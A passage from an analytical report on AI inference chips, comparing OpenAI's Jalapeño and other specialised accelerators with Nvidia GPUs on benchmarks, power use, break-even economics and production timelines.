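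If every chip fell short by half, the growth factor would stay the same, but the shortfall probably varies because developers put more work into some chips than others. *AgentX* (Quilici, Shan and Ibarra, 2026) reports that Nvidia's older Hopper GPUs struggle with Kimi K3, partly because nobody has prioritised tuning them for it. The index is a better guide to inference than peak arithmetic, but a forecaster using it for a single chip should allow for an error of about a factor of two.

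### OpenAI's tests of Jalapeño

OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026) contains the most detailed public results for a new inference chip. OpenAI used InferenceX, a public benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis that covers the whole process of serving a request. Each request had about 8,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens, and the systems generated one token at a time, without speculative decoding. Token figures in the table include both input and output.

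| Model | Nvidia system | Tokens per second per kW, Jalapeño and Nvidia | Ratio | Fastest output for one user, tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS 120B | GB200 | 85,448 and 44,960 | 1.9 | 1,459 and 535 |
| DeepSeek R1 670B | GB300 | 19,641 and 11,781 | 1.7 | 700 and 169 |
| Kimi K2.5 1T | GB300 | 18,195 and 11,862 | 1.5 | 694 and 182 |

The shortest time to complete an answer also fell, from 1.80 to 1.03 seconds on GPT-OSS, from 5.99 to 1.65 on DeepSeek R1 and from 5.31 to 1.56 on Kimi K2.5. The largest efficiency gain is against the GB200, the older of the two Nvidia systems. TechRadar's *OpenAI lifts the lid on its in-house Jalapeño chip* points out that OpenAI published no GB300 result for GPT-OSS.

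The ratios use rated power: 700 watts for Jalapeño, 1,200 for the GB200 and 1,400 for the GB300. In the tests, Jalapeño never drew more than 550 watts for a sustained period. Using 550 watts would raise its results by 27 per cent, but a fair comparison would also need the actual draw of the Nvidia chips, which may have been below their rating too. Golden and colleagues found that Nvidia's older A100 and H100 draw 50 to 60 per cent of rated power during decode.

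TechRadar also objects that comparing chips per kilowatt favours Jalapeño, which is smaller. Multiplying each result by the chip's rated power gives the output per chip. On that basis Jalapeño produces 1.1 times as much as a GB200 on GPT-OSS, but only 0.83 times as much as a GB300 on DeepSeek R1 and 0.77 times as much on Kimi K2.5. A million Jalapeños would therefore do the work of roughly 800,000 GB300s on the two larger models, but a gigawatt of Jalapeños would do the work of 1.5 to 1.7 gigawatts of GB300s. The comparison per gigawatt matters more to OpenAI, which Shan and colleagues describe as short of data-centre power rather than money or floor space.

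Chips account for only part of a system's power. Shan and colleagues put a 128-chip Jalapeño system at about 160 kilowatts, or 1.25 kilowatts per chip. At rated power, the chips use 90 kilowatts of this, and host processors, network switches and other equipment use the rest. OpenAI's ratios leave out this extra power for both chips being compared. In a separate comparison by total site power, Shan and colleagues still find Jalapeño ahead of Blackwell in almost all scenarios.

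Jalapeño's lead is much larger at high speeds. The GB300 can generate at most 169 tokens a second for one user on DeepSeek R1, and at that speed its total output is only 118 tokens a second per kilowatt. Jalapeño produces 12,258 at the same speed, or 104 times as much. Few operators would run a GB300 this way for ordinary traffic, so the ratio of 104 applies only to demand that needs such speed. The ratios of 1.5 to 1.9 are a better starting point for forecasting total capacity.

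OpenAI supplied all these numbers, although SemiAnalysis staff watched the benchmark run in OpenAI's laboratory and confirmed that answers to a set of maths problems were as accurate as those from Nvidia chips. The results are also early. In under two weeks, software changes more than doubled Jalapeño's throughput at some speeds, and a revised version of the chip, already in the factory in August, should deliver about 25 per cent more throughput per watt.

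A comparison with Nvidia's Vera Rubin platform is missing, which OpenAI itself acknowledged, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s Jalapeno chip outperformed the GB300 on power and speed*. Shan and colleagues consider Rubin the fairer rival because it uses the same generation of HBM and was beginning to reach customers when OpenAI had only engineering samples. They compared Jalapeño with the results that Nvidia and the cloud company CoreWeave published for Rubin in July. Jalapeño produced more output tokens per megawatt, even though only Rubin benefited from speculative decoding.

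Combining the published ratios does not give the size of this lead, because they come from different tests. Shan and colleagues also report that Vera Rubin delivers 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of the GB200. Dividing Jalapeño's 1.9 by 5.4 would put it at about a third of Rubin's efficiency, but Jalapeño was more efficient in the direct comparison.

### Power drawn by idle chips

Golden and colleagues studied Cerebras, SambaNova, Groq, Intel's Gaudi and Google's TPU v5e alongside Nvidia and AMD GPUs. For most of these platforms, they measured power at idle and during prefill and decode with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

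| Platform | Idle power, share of rated power | Power during decode, share of rated power |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia A100 and H100 | 20% | 50–60% |
| AMD MI300X | 20% | 80% |
| Gaudi | 30% | 45–60% |
| SambaNova | 40% | 75% |
| Cerebras | 80% | 100% |

Golden and colleagues write that the three specialised platforms' idle power is 10 to 60 per cent higher than that of GPUs, but the measurements show that the difference is 10 to 60 percentage points of rated power. An idle Cerebras system draws four times as much as an idle GPU, relative to its rated power.

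Idle power matters because demand for inference rises and falls during the day. If a chip is busy for a fraction *u* of the time and draws a fraction *i* of its full power when idle, its energy per token compared with constant use is

[*u* + *i*(1 − *u*)] / *u*

At 25 per cent utilisation, this is 1.6 for a chip with the GPUs' idle power and 3.4 for one with Cerebras's. The next table applies the formula to a hypothetical specialised chip that produces twice as many tokens per joule as a GPU when both are always busy. It assumes both chips draw full rated power whenever they are working.

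| Utilisation of both chips | Advantage with 30% idle power | With 40% | With 80% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 50% | 1.8 | 1.7 | 1.3 |
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 |
| 10% | 1.5 | 1.2 | 0.7 |

If a chip's idle power is 80 per cent of its full power, its advantage disappears when utilisation falls to about 29 per cent. The measured threshold for Cerebras is similar, as its energy per token equalled that of a cluster of 32 H100s when it was busy 34 per cent of the time. This is a problem for chips sold mainly on speed, because a service that promises instant answers needs spare capacity that sits idle between sudden peaks.

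Batch size also affects the comparison. For a 70-billion-parameter model with a 128,000-token context, Golden and colleagues calculate that Cerebras offers the best combination of speed and energy use in small batches, but that the H100, MI300X, TPU and SambaNova are better choices in large ones. A single performance-per-watt figure for Cerebras would therefore be wrong for much of its possible use.

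These measurements have some limits. The team took GPU power readings from the GPUs themselves but measured the Cerebras and SambaNova systems at the units that distribute electricity to the racks, so the readings for those two systems probably include some supporting equipment. The Gaudi chip was first-generation, the SambaNova power figures came from an older model, and the study included no Blackwell GPUs. The idle figures give a forecaster good reason to ask about idle power, but they are weak evidence about chips that will go on sale in 2027.

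### Benchmarks that replay coding agents

A request with 8,000 tokens of input resembles a question about a short document. Agents instead send hundreds of requests in a row, each repeating most of the previous one. The system can reuse the repeated part if it is still cached in memory. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* predicts that a shortage of computing will affect such long-context work in particular, so added capacity would matter most there.

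AgentPerf, a benchmark from Artificial Analysis, replays recorded sessions in which coding agents fix problems in public software. Artificial Analysis' *First results from AA-AgentPerf* (2026) describes sessions of up to 200 turns, with an average input of about 27,000 tokens per request. The benchmark has three speed levels for DeepSeek V4 Pro, the first model tested. The lowest requires 20 tokens a second for each agent and the highest requires 180. Three-quarters of requests must meet the target. At the highest level, 95 per cent of answers must also begin within three seconds.

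The first results covered only Nvidia and AMD GPUs, with Blackwell well ahead. Nvidia reports that its GB300 racks serve up to 20 times as many agents per megawatt as the H200 at the highest speed level. The Inference Performance Index implies a gain of only about fourfold per watt for the same two chips. The speed requirement probably explains much of the difference, since the H200 can serve very few agents at 180 tokens a second. Tuning may explain some of the rest, because Nvidia configured the GB300, while Artificial Analysis configured the H200 and warned that it might perform better with further tuning.

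A similar discrepancy has appeared for Rubin. In November NVIDIA (2026) published results from MLPerf Endpoints, part of an industry benchmark series. ServerNews' *Платформа NVIDIA Vera Rubin обошла конкурентов во всех тестах MLPerf Training v6.1* reports that, in preliminary results, Vera Rubin achieved more than ten times the GB300's throughput per watt on Kimi K3 at the same response speed. In training tests, its advantage per GPU was at most twofold. A start-up that reports a tenfold gain over the GB300 at one chosen speed may therefore have no advantage over Rubin, the GPU it will compete with.

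AgentX, which SemiAnalysis released in August 2026, uses longer sessions. Its data come from 393 recordings of people working with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. SemiAnalysis' *AgentX Methodology and Datasets* explains that the published version removes the text and code but keeps each request's length and timing and how much of it repeats earlier material. In the DeepSeek V4 Pro tests, the median request had 88,000 tokens of input and 413 of output, and a tenth of requests had more than 272,000 tokens of input.

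Memory capacity clearly affects these workloads. The B300 has 50 per cent more HBM than the B200, but a server with eight B300s held nearly twice as much cached context as the B200 server (about 43 million tokens, compared with 22 million), because the weights take up the same space in both. With 384 agents, the B300 server had 91 per cent of the context it needed in HBM. The B200 server had only 73 per cent with 196 agents, and had to fetch much of the rest from slower memory.

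Software can matter as much as the chip. Before August 21, AMD's MI355X matched Nvidia's B200 on performance per dollar in one AgentX comparison. Improvements to vLLM, a widely used program for serving models, then put the B200 ahead without a hardware change. On another model, one configuration reused only 29 per cent of the cached context when 96 per cent was theoretically available, because requests often went to a processor that did not hold the relevant part. Quilici and colleagues count more than 70 software improvements that developers made using AgentX as their test.

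Specialised chips often start with less mature software, but it is hard to predict how much they will gain from better software. Golden and colleagues tested 13 versions of Groq's software over six months and found no significant change in speed. On the H100, by contrast, switching off standard optimisations made each token take up to 2.1 times as long. Getting a Llama model to run on nine racks of Groq hardware took about a year and a half, and it worked only with versions that Groq's engineers had compiled by hand. OpenAI adapted Jalapeño to new models much faster.

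A comparison should therefore match software as well as hardware. Shan and colleagues tried to do this by comparing Rubin's first results with the GB200's results from 2025, when that system was at a similar stage. Jalapeño had no AgentX results when they wrote, and they caution that strong performance on 8,000-token requests may not carry over to long sessions.

### The conversion rule

Once a forecaster has a suitable performance figure, three quantities determine the capacity of an installation:

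capacity = power × performance per watt × utilisation

When chips serve Kimi K2.5 with the request lengths in OpenAI's test, one-ninth of the tokens are output. Jalapeño's 18,195 tokens a second per kilowatt therefore include about 2,020 output tokens, and the GB300's 11,862 include about 1,320. At full load, 100 megawatts of chips, counted by rated power, would generate 202 million output tokens a second with Jalapeño and 132 million with the GB300.

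Suppose the GPUs are busy 60 per cent of the time and the Jalapeños 50 per cent, because they can run fewer kinds of work. Average output is then 101 million tokens a second for Jalapeño and 79 million for the GB300, and Jalapeño's advantage falls from 1.53 times to 1.28 times. If the same electricity would otherwise have powered GPUs, the specialised chips add only the difference, 22 million tokens a second, to the world's capacity.

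All three quantities must cover the same equipment. A data centre's power contract includes cooling, networks and host processors, so a figure per kilowatt of chip power overstates what each contracted megawatt can produce. At 160 kilowatts for 128 chips, 100 megawatts would supply about 80,000 Jalapeños before cooling, whereas dividing by 700 watts of chip power gives 143,000.

Idle power affects the capacity forecast only when the limit is the electricity used over a year. It then counts in full, and the forecaster should correct performance per watt with the formula above. If the limit is instead the site's maximum power, the operator installs as many chips as the site can run at full load, so their idle draw doesn't change peak capacity. Low idle power still has some value in this case, because the operator can use the spare electricity for other machines at quiet times.

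The comparison must also use the GPU on sale in the same year. OpenAI planned to begin deploying Jalapeño at the end of 2026, and Shan and colleagues expect most of the scheduled output in late 2027, when Rubin will be the main alternative. The Inference Performance Index puts a Rubin GPU at 2.2 times a GB300, but Rubin also draws 1.3 to 1.6 times as much power, so its performance per watt is roughly 1.3 to 1.7 times the GB300's. Jalapeño's is 1.5 to 1.7 times the GB300's, or 0.9 to 1.3 times Rubin's.

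This estimate is useful only as a warning about scale, because it combines a modelled ratio for long contexts with measured ratios for short ones. The division that put Jalapeño at a third of Rubin has the same weakness. The direct comparison by Shan and colleagues is more favourable to Jalapeño and deserves more weight, but it covers only short requests. Forecasts that assume Jalapeño will keep its full lead over Blackwell when it ships in volume are probably too optimistic.

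### Counts and export rules based on arithmetic

The H100 and H200 use the same processor die, according to an analysis of chip exports to China by IFP, an American think tank. The H200 is better at inference because it has six stacks of HBM to the H100's five, and its HBM is a more advanced type. Epoch AI still counts each chip as one H100-equivalent because its figures don't account for memory.

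American export controls use a similar measure, total processing performance, which multiplies a chip's peak arithmetic rate by the number of bits in each operation. Both Hopper chips score almost ten times the threshold that IFP cites. A chip with a tenth of the H100's score would be close to that threshold even if it could read its memory 24 times as fast as the H100. A limit on arithmetic alone would therefore treat a fast decode chip as a minor product, and a country or company could gain much more inference capacity than its total of H100-equivalents suggests.

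## When a specialised chip pays for itself

An efficient chip adds capacity only if somebody finds it worth making. The designer has to pay for engineers, software and masks before the factory delivers the first chip, and this fixed cost is much the same for a thousand chips as for a million. Whether a project makes sense therefore depends on volume, and also on time, because competing GPUs keep improving.

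### The break-even volume

A project breaks even after

*N* = *F* / *s*

replacements, where *F* is the fixed cost and *s* is the saving on each GPU replaced. The saving is what the GPU would have cost to buy and run, minus the cost of enough specialised chips to do the same work.

Suppose a GPU costs $36,000 and the specialised chips that replace it together cost $24,000 to make. Each replacement saves $12,000, so a company must replace about 42,000 GPUs to recover a fixed cost of $500 million. If two small chips do the work of one GPU, the company has to make about 84,000 chips.

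Most of the saving has to come from a lower purchase price. A GPU that draws 1.4 kilowatts around the clock for five years uses about 61,000 kilowatt-hours, which cost $4,300 at 7 cents each. A chip with 1.5 times the performance per watt would save a third of that, or about $1,400, for the same work. If electricity were the only saving, the project would have to replace about 350,000 GPUs to pay for itself.

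A start-up also has to share the saving with its customers. If it sells the replacement for $30,000, the customer keeps half of the $12,000 saving and the start-up has to sell 83,000 replacements to break even. A company that designs a chip for its own use keeps the whole saving, apart from the margin it pays to its design and manufacturing partners.

Estimates of the fixed cost at 3 nanometres, the process behind the latest AI chips from Google, Amazon and Microsoft, vary widely. The semiconductor company VBsemi lists $581 million, compared with $449 million at 5 nanometres and $724 million at 2 nanometres. These figures probably come from the consultancy International Business Strategies (IBS), which estimates $725 million for a large 2-nanometre chip. About $314 million of that is for software and $154 million for verification (checking that the design behaves correctly), according to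 Tom's Hardware's *Firm Estimates a 2nm Chip Now Costs $725 Million to Design*. Industry experts told Reuters that one version of a chip like OpenAI's could cost up to $500 million, and that supporting software and hardware could double that (Kowatek's *OpenAI’s secret weapon against Nvidia dependence takes shape*).

Some analysts consider such figures far too high. SemiAnalysis worked with several start-ups that made 7-nanometre chips for $50 million to $75 million, including software, while VBsemi lists $249 million for that generation. Semiconductor Engineering doubts an IBS estimate of $542 million for a 5-nanometre chip, because at that price only two or three such chips would exist. Part of the gap comes from the assumptions. TechSpot's *A 2nm-capable wafer fab will come with a $28 billion tag* explains that the IBS figure for 2 nanometres is for a company that starts from scratch,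 with no earlier designs to reuse.

The table applies the $12,000 saving to this range. The lowest figure assumes that start-ups can undercut the published 3-nanometre estimate by as much as they did at 7 nanometres. The second is one third of an analyst's estimate of nearly $1 billion for Apple's three M3 processors, reported in Tom's Hardware's *Apple Spent $1 Billion to Tape Out New M3 Processors*.

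| Basis of the estimate | Fixed cost | Replacements to break even |
|---|---|---|
| Start-up with a lean design | about $150 million | 12,500 |
| One Apple M3 processor | about $330 million | 28,000 |
| Reuters, one version of a chip | $500 million | 42,000 |
| VBsemi, 3 nanometres | $581 million | 48,000 |
| Reuters, with supporting software and hardware | $1 billion | 83,000 |

Half a billion dollars is a reasonable central estimate for the cost of developing a large AI chip. Industry sources still gave roughly that figure in August 2026, according to NDTV's *Anthropic To Build In-House Chip Design Team For Claude, Hire Engineers*.

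### How long a lead lasts

If the performance that a dollar buys in GPUs grows by a factor *g* each year, GPUs are *g*^*t* times as good after *t* years. A chip that starts with a lead of *L* therefore loses it after

*T* = ln *L* / ln *g*

years. Epoch AI estimates that the performance per dollar of all AI chips sold has grown by 49 per cent a year since 2023, with a 90 per cent range of 36 to 66 per cent. At 49 per cent, a 1.5-times lead lasts one year.

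Performance per dollar rose by only 6 per cent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell.

| Yearly improvement | 1.5-times lead lasts | 2-times lead lasts | 3-times lead lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6% (2023 to mid-2024) | 7.0 years | 11.9 years | 18.9 years |
| 36% | 1.3 years | 2.3 years | 3.6 years |
| 49% (average) | 1.0 years | 1.7 years | 2.8 years |
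| 66% | 0.8 years | 1.4 years | 2.2 years |
| 100% (Blackwell's arrival) | 0.6 years | 1.0 years | 1.6 years |

A chip that goes on sale just after a new Nvidia generation can therefore stay ahead longer than one that arrives just before. Epoch AI's figure is an imperfect guide here because it covers custom accelerators as well as GPUs and uses peak arithmetic performance. Blackwell improved more on serving agents than on arithmetic, so a specialised chip's lead over GPUs in inference may have shrunk faster than the average rate implies.

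Google's TPU v6e quickly lost much of its price-performance lead over Nvidia's chips. In the third quarter of 2024, a dollar spent on it bought 6.3 times as much peak performance as a dollar spent on H100s, according to Epoch AI. By the end of 2025, the ratio had fallen to 2.5 against Nvidia's newer GB300. Much of the remaining lead comes from Nvidia's profit margin, so each new TPU will have that part of the advantage too unless Nvidia cuts its prices.

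A shrinking lead also raises the break-even volume. In the illustration, the specialised chip starts with a 1.5-times lead, because $36,000 of GPU does the same work as $24,000 of specialised chips. The GPU price then falls by a third over the year. If the company installs its chips at a steady pace over that year, the average saving per replacement drops from $12,000 to about $5,600, and break-even rises from 42,000 replacements to about 89,000.

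Delays are expensive for the same reason. If the chip is three months late, the initial saving falls from $12,000 to about $8,600, a loss of $340 million on 100,000 replacements. *The EDA Primer* (Wong, Patel and Kundojjala, 2026) explains that the first version of a chip rarely goes into production. A corrected version adds months to the schedule and needs new masks, which cost tens of millions of dollars. In this example, the three-month delay costs several times as much as the masks.

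A specialised chip loses part of its lead while it is being designed, because GPUs keep improving. If GPUs improve at the average rate, a chip designed to offer three times the performance per dollar of today's GPUs will offer only 1.35 times that of the GPUs available when it ships in two years.

A company must bring out new chips regularly to keep a lead. OpenAI (2026) describes Jalapeño as the first of several generations, and Meta plans a new inference chip about every six months. Two designs a year at $500 million each would need 83,000 replacements a year to break even, even if each replacement saved the full $12,000. Successors should cost less than a first chip because they can reuse much of its design. Wong and colleagues estimate that 20 to 30 per cent of the design code in most modern chips is custom work and the rest comes from ready-made blocks.

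### Thompson and Spanuth's model of leaving general-purpose chips

Thompson and Spanuth (2018), in *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*, apply similar reasoning to CPUs, the universal processors in ordinary computers. A user can buy one specialised chip and keep it, or spend the same money on a series of improving CPUs. The specialised chip is the better choice if it does more work over the whole period:

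*P*ₛ × *T* > *P*ᵤ × (*e*^(*rT*) − 1) / *r*

*P*ₛ and *P*ᵤ are the starting performance of the specialised and universal chips, and *r* is the continuous rate at which universal chips improve. *T* is how many years of universal chips the specialised chip's price would have bought, so a more expensive specialised chip has a longer *T*.

When CPUs improved by 48 per cent a year, at the height of Moore's law, a chip with twice their performance satisfied the inequality only if *T* was below 3.2 years. At 8 per cent a year, the rate from 2008 to 2013, the limit rises to 16 years. The user can then accept a much higher price, so the designer can recover the fixed cost from fewer chips. Thompson and Spanuth calculated how many chips a designer had to make for specialisation to pay off.

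| Starting speed advantage | CPUs improve 48% a year | CPUs improve 8% a year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 83,000 chips | 15,000 chips |
| 2 times | 1,000,000 chips | 81,000 chips |

In a forecast of inference chips, the general-purpose option is the GPU instead of the CPU. AI chips are improving by 49 per cent a year, about as fast as CPUs did when specialised chips struggled to compete. The million-chip threshold does not apply directly, because a designer now spends far more than the $80 million that Thompson and Spanuth gave for a leading-edge chip in 2018, but also saves far more by replacing a GPU than by replacing a CPU. A modest advantage over fast-improving GPUs is still a weak reason to design a new chip, unless the buyer is very large.

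In the model, slower improvement in universal chips also means that fewer people replace them, which leaves manufacturers less money for the next generation and slows progress again. Users whose work suits specialised chips then switch to them, which shrinks the market for universal chips further. GPUs show no sign of this yet, since their performance per dollar grew faster in 2025 than in 2023.

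Thompson and Spanuth list four features of work that suits specialised hardware. Such work runs in parallel, follows a regular pattern, needs few memory accesses for each calculation and tolerates low numerical precision. Decode has three of these features, but it needs many memory accesses for each calculation.

### Older and cheaper factory processes

A designer can also lower the fixed cost by choosing an older manufacturing process. Michael Taylor's group, then at the University of California San Diego, studied this choice for "ASIC Clouds", its term for data centres full of chips for a single task. Under the group's proposed "two-for-two" rule, such a project at least breaks even if running the task already costs more than twice the fixed cost and the new chips at least halve the cost per unit of work.

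The rule is one case of a general formula. If a company spends *B* on a task and new chips reduce its cost by a factor *k*, the company saves *B*(1 − 1/*k*). It recovers the fixed cost when

*B* = *F* × *k* / (*k* − 1)

If *k* = 2, the company needs to be spending twice the fixed cost. If *k* = 1.5, it needs to be spending three times the fixed cost, which for a chip with a fixed cost of $500 million is $1.5 billion, the price of the 42,000 GPUs in the first illustration.

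*Moonwalk* (Khazraee, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) added up the costs of labour, design tools, licensed circuits, masks and packaging for chips on eight manufacturing processes. A set of masks cost $65,000 at 250 nanometres and $5.7 million at 16 nanometres, the newest process in the study. The team then worked out which process gave the lowest total cost for each of four tasks, including running a neural network. The baseline for the neural network was an Nvidia K20X GPU, with a lifetime cost of $17,580 per trillion operations a second. Chips made on processes older than 40 nanometres were too slow to run the network within the required response time.

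| Process | Fixed cost | Lifetime cost per trillion operations a second | Cheapest when the GPUs would cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 nm | $3.3 million | $100 | $3 million to $326 million |
| 28 nm | $4.3 million | $44 | $326 million to $2.9 billion |
| 16 nm | $8.6 million | $18 | more than $2.9 billion |

The thresholds are high because the 40-nanometre chip already saves more than 99 per cent of the GPU cost. Moving to 28 nanometres saves another 0.32 per cent of that cost but adds about $1 million to the fixed cost, so it pays only when the GPU cost exceeds $326 million. The same calculation gives the 16-nanometre threshold.

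Today's inference chips, by contrast, often have less than a twofold advantage over current GPUs. In this study, going back from 16 to 28 nanometres raised the lifetime cost 2.5-fold, so a chip on an old process would usually lose its advantage. The largest buyers are also well above the thresholds, since by Epoch AI's figures total spending on AI chips was $60 billion in the last quarter of 2025 alone.

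The choice between neighbouring processes is closer. By VBsemi's figures, designing a chip at 3 nanometres costs $132 million more than at 5. That adds about $3,100 each over 42,000 replacements, but only $264 each over 500,000. SemiAnalysis says most designs fit only about 30 per cent more transistors into the same area at 3 nanometres, rather than the advertised 56 per cent, which could make each transistor more expensive. A company that needs few chips may therefore do better to stay one generation behind. Meta made its first inference chip at 7 nanometres and its second at 5, and has reportedly moved to 3 for later ones.

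### Reasons to switch

When power is scarce, an efficient chip is worth much more than what it saves on electricity. If a site has reached its power limit, chips with 1.5 times the performance per watt increase its output by half, and the gain is whatever customers will pay for the extra output. Large buyers now state some orders in units of power. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* (2026) describes agreements for OpenAI to receive 10 gigawatts of accelerators from Broadcom and 2 gigawatts of Trainium capacity from Amazon. This suggests that electricity is central to the buyers' planning, but it does not prove that they chose those chips for their efficiency.

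Nvidia's margin gives buyers a more direct financial reason to choose specialised chips. Google says the total cost of owning a TPU v7 is about 44 per cent lower than for a GB200, and Microsoft says its Maia 200 has 30 per cent better performance per dollar than the best other hardware it uses. Both companies are describing their own chips. After adjusting for the TPU's slightly lower peak rate, Google's figure implies about 1.65 times as much arithmetic per dollar. At the average rate of improvement, Google's lead would last 15 months and Microsoft's eight. Martindale (2026), in *Anthropic co-designing custom AI inference chips to bypass costly Nvidia GPUs*, also gives the high price of GPUs as a reason for Anthropic's chip project.

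A specialised chip can pay for itself through speed even if it does not save any money. Goldman (2026) reports in *After Nvidia’s Groq deal, meet the other AI chip startups* that Cerebras's chief executive, Andrew Feldman, has argued that speed is the entire value of a new category of inference chips. Feldman sells fast chips, so Nvidia's deal with Groq is better evidence of demand. The market for fast answers does not need to be large. If customers pay an extra $1 per million output tokens, recovering a $500 million fixed cost takes 500 trillion tokens, before any extra running costs. Epoch AI estimates that the chips sold by the end of 2025 could generate between 500 million and 20 billion output tokens a second, depending on the length of requests. Even at the lower rate, 500 trillion tokens would be about 3 per cent of a year's output.

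Designing a chip can help a company negotiate with suppliers even if it makes few of them. OpenAI saw its first chip project mainly as a way to gain such leverage, according to a Reuters report summarised by The Decoder. A company that spends $10 billion on GPUs saves $500 million if the threat of switching gets it a 5 per cent discount. The design then pays for itself without adding capacity, so the announcement of a chip is not evidence of large-scale production. A custom chip also gives limited protection against shortages when it comes from the same manufacturer that makes the GPUs. Tom's Hardware reports that the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes the custom chips of all five large American companies that design their own.

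Air cooling matters mainly to ordinary businesses. *Power-efficient inference chips let enterprises own AI hardware* (Stevens, 2026) reports the views of the head of product at Axelera, a Dutch company that has announced a 400-watt chip and a 6-kilowatt server. An existing air-cooled rack can handle 20 to 30 kilowatts, enough for three to five of these servers. A GPU rack costs at least $1 million and usually needs liquid cooling. Axelera says its server will perform like leading GPUs, but that claim needs independent tests. If these servers sell, they could use electricity and floor space that liquid-cooled GPU racks cannot, and so displace fewer GPUs than a chip for large AI data centres would.

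### Reasons to stay with GPUs

Software makes up 43 per cent of IBS's cost estimate for a 2-nanometre chip, more than any other item. Most AI developers write for CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform, and a new chip needs its own versions of the tools and of the code for each model. A company that serves a few models of its own can manage this cost, but a start-up with many customers has to support whatever models they choose. Immature software hampered Intel's Gaudi 3, and Intel cut its shipment target for the chip by more than 30 per cent in 2024.

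The work a chip is meant to do can change while engineers are still designing it. Microsoft reportedly designed its first Maia chip more for image processing than for generative AI, and never used it for AI services at scale. Its successor was about six months late, partly because OpenAI asked for changes. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026) found that long agent sessions grew to dominate inference traffic in the nine months between November 2025 and August 2026. Most companies need longer than that to design a chip and bring it into production.

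A buyer can include this risk in the break-even formula. If there is a 30 per cent chance that the chip will be useless by the time it arrives, the expected saving falls by 30 per cent and break-even rises from 42,000 replacements to about 60,000. Designers can lower the risk by making the chip more flexible, but this usually makes it less efficient.

Resale value also favours GPUs, because many companies can use them for many kinds of work. A second-hand inference chip appeals to fewer buyers, especially if its designer has never released its software. Suppose the $36,000 GPU sells for a quarter of its price after its first use, while the specialised chips are worth nothing. The GPU owner gets back $9,000, which reduces the saving from $12,000 to $3,000 and raises break-even to 167,000 replacements. There is little evidence about resale prices for custom accelerators, since Google and Amazon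 have mostly kept theirs and rented out access.

Finally, most specialised inference chips cannot train models. Deloitte projected that inference would make up two-thirds of AI computing in 2026, which would leave a third that these chips could not do. A GPU can also switch to training when chatbot use falls, while an inference chip sits idle. Companies can limit this problem by using specialised chips for the steady part of their inference demand and GPUs for the peaks and for training. Meta, similarly, has installed hundreds of thousands of its own chips for inference and still buys Nvidia GPUs to train its most advanced models.

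### Why the largest AI companies adopt first

The fixed cost is relatively small for a company that already uses a very large number of GPUs. If each GPU in the first illustration has the capacity of 2.5 H100s, the 42,000 replacements needed to break even equal about 6 per cent of OpenAI's computing capacity at the end of 2025. A business with 1,000 GPUs would have to save $500,000 on each one to break even, more than ten times what the GPU costs.

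A company that develops its own models also knows more about what its chips will have to do, whereas an independent designer has to guess what its customers will run in two years. OpenAI designed Jalapeño around its plans for future models and the software that serves them. Such a company can also adapt its models to the chip.

Smaller users could in principle share a chip, but Thompson and Spanuth note that users who cannot coordinate their demand tend to stay on general-purpose hardware. Cloud companies and start-ups partly solve this by selling one design to many customers. They then take on the cost of supporting all those customers' models and the risk of attracting too few customers.

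### Does AI-assisted design lower the fixed cost?

OpenAI reports that Jalapeño went from initial design to tape-out, when a finished design goes to the factory, in nine months. It partly credits its own AI models and believes this is the fastest development of any comparable chip. The whole project, from the start of OpenAI's collaboration with Broadcom to running engineering samples, took more than two years. The companies had already been working together for 18 months when they announced their partnership in October 2025, according to Maginative's *OpenAI and Broadcom to co-design custom AI chips*, and the samples were running by June 2026.

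Anthropic is trying a similar approach. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discusses Claude's Role in Its Custom Chip Engineering* (2026) describes a team of 15 people who use Claude for design and engineering tasks and reportedly expect to develop a chip faster than Nvidia or AMD. Anthropic has not yet shown a finished chip, so this is still a forecast.

AI can help with much of the work, because verification and programming both produce results that a computer can check. Verification takes up to 70 per cent of the effort in some projects, according to Wong and colleagues. If AI halved the software and verification costs in IBS's estimate, the total would fall by about a third, from $725 million to $491 million. AI would not make masks cheaper or shorten the three to four months that a factory needs to process the wafers.

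Chips are also becoming harder to design. Wong and colleagues estimate that complexity grows by about 50 per cent a year and designers' productivity by about 20 per cent, so each year's chips need about 25 per cent more design effort than the previous year's. At that rate, the added effort would cancel out a one-off saving of a third in less than two years. So far, there is better evidence that AI makes chip design faster than that it makes it cheaper, and no company has published accounts showing that AI reduced the total cost of a large AI chip.

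Designing a chip faster may be worth more than designing it more cheaply. In the first illustration, cutting the fixed cost by a third lowers break-even from 42,000 replacements to 28,000. If the same chip instead arrives six months earlier, it competes with GPUs that are about 18 per cent less cost-effective. The saving on each replacement then rises to about $19,900, and break-even falls to 25,000.

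Nvidia can also use AI to design chips, and is already developing AI agents to do so. If AI raised the yearly improvement in GPUs from 49 per cent to 100 per cent, a rival's 1.5-times lead would last seven months instead of a year.

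## From design to volume production

A chip design adds computing capacity only after a factory has made the chips and someone has installed them. OpenAI took about 16 months to bring Jalapeño to tape-out and has scheduled most of the output for about two years after that. Much can go wrong between tape-out and volume production, and company announcements often don't make clear how far a chip has got.

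### The stages and how long they take

The durations in the table come from a few recent projects, mostly Jalapeño. Shan and colleagues call its development extremely fast, so the early stages will probably take other companies longer.

| Stage | Duration | Case | Common causes of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Design, up to tape-out | 16 months | Jalapeño | Verification, changed requirements |
| Tape-out to first samples | 6 months | Jalapeño | Queues for the factory and packaging |
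| Testing the samples | 3 months | Jalapeño, to first benchmarks | Immature software |
| Corrected version, if needed | about 6 months | Jalapeño's factory time again | Faults that need new masks |
| Customer qualification | about 5 months | Jalapeño, August to January | Failures in continuous use |
| Rise to full volume | about 12 months | Jalapeño, during 2027 | Faulty chips, shortages of parts |
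| Rack assembly | up to 3 months for the first racks | Etched | A single missing component |
| Installation | days to more than a year | d-Matrix and Cerebras | Land, power connections, construction |

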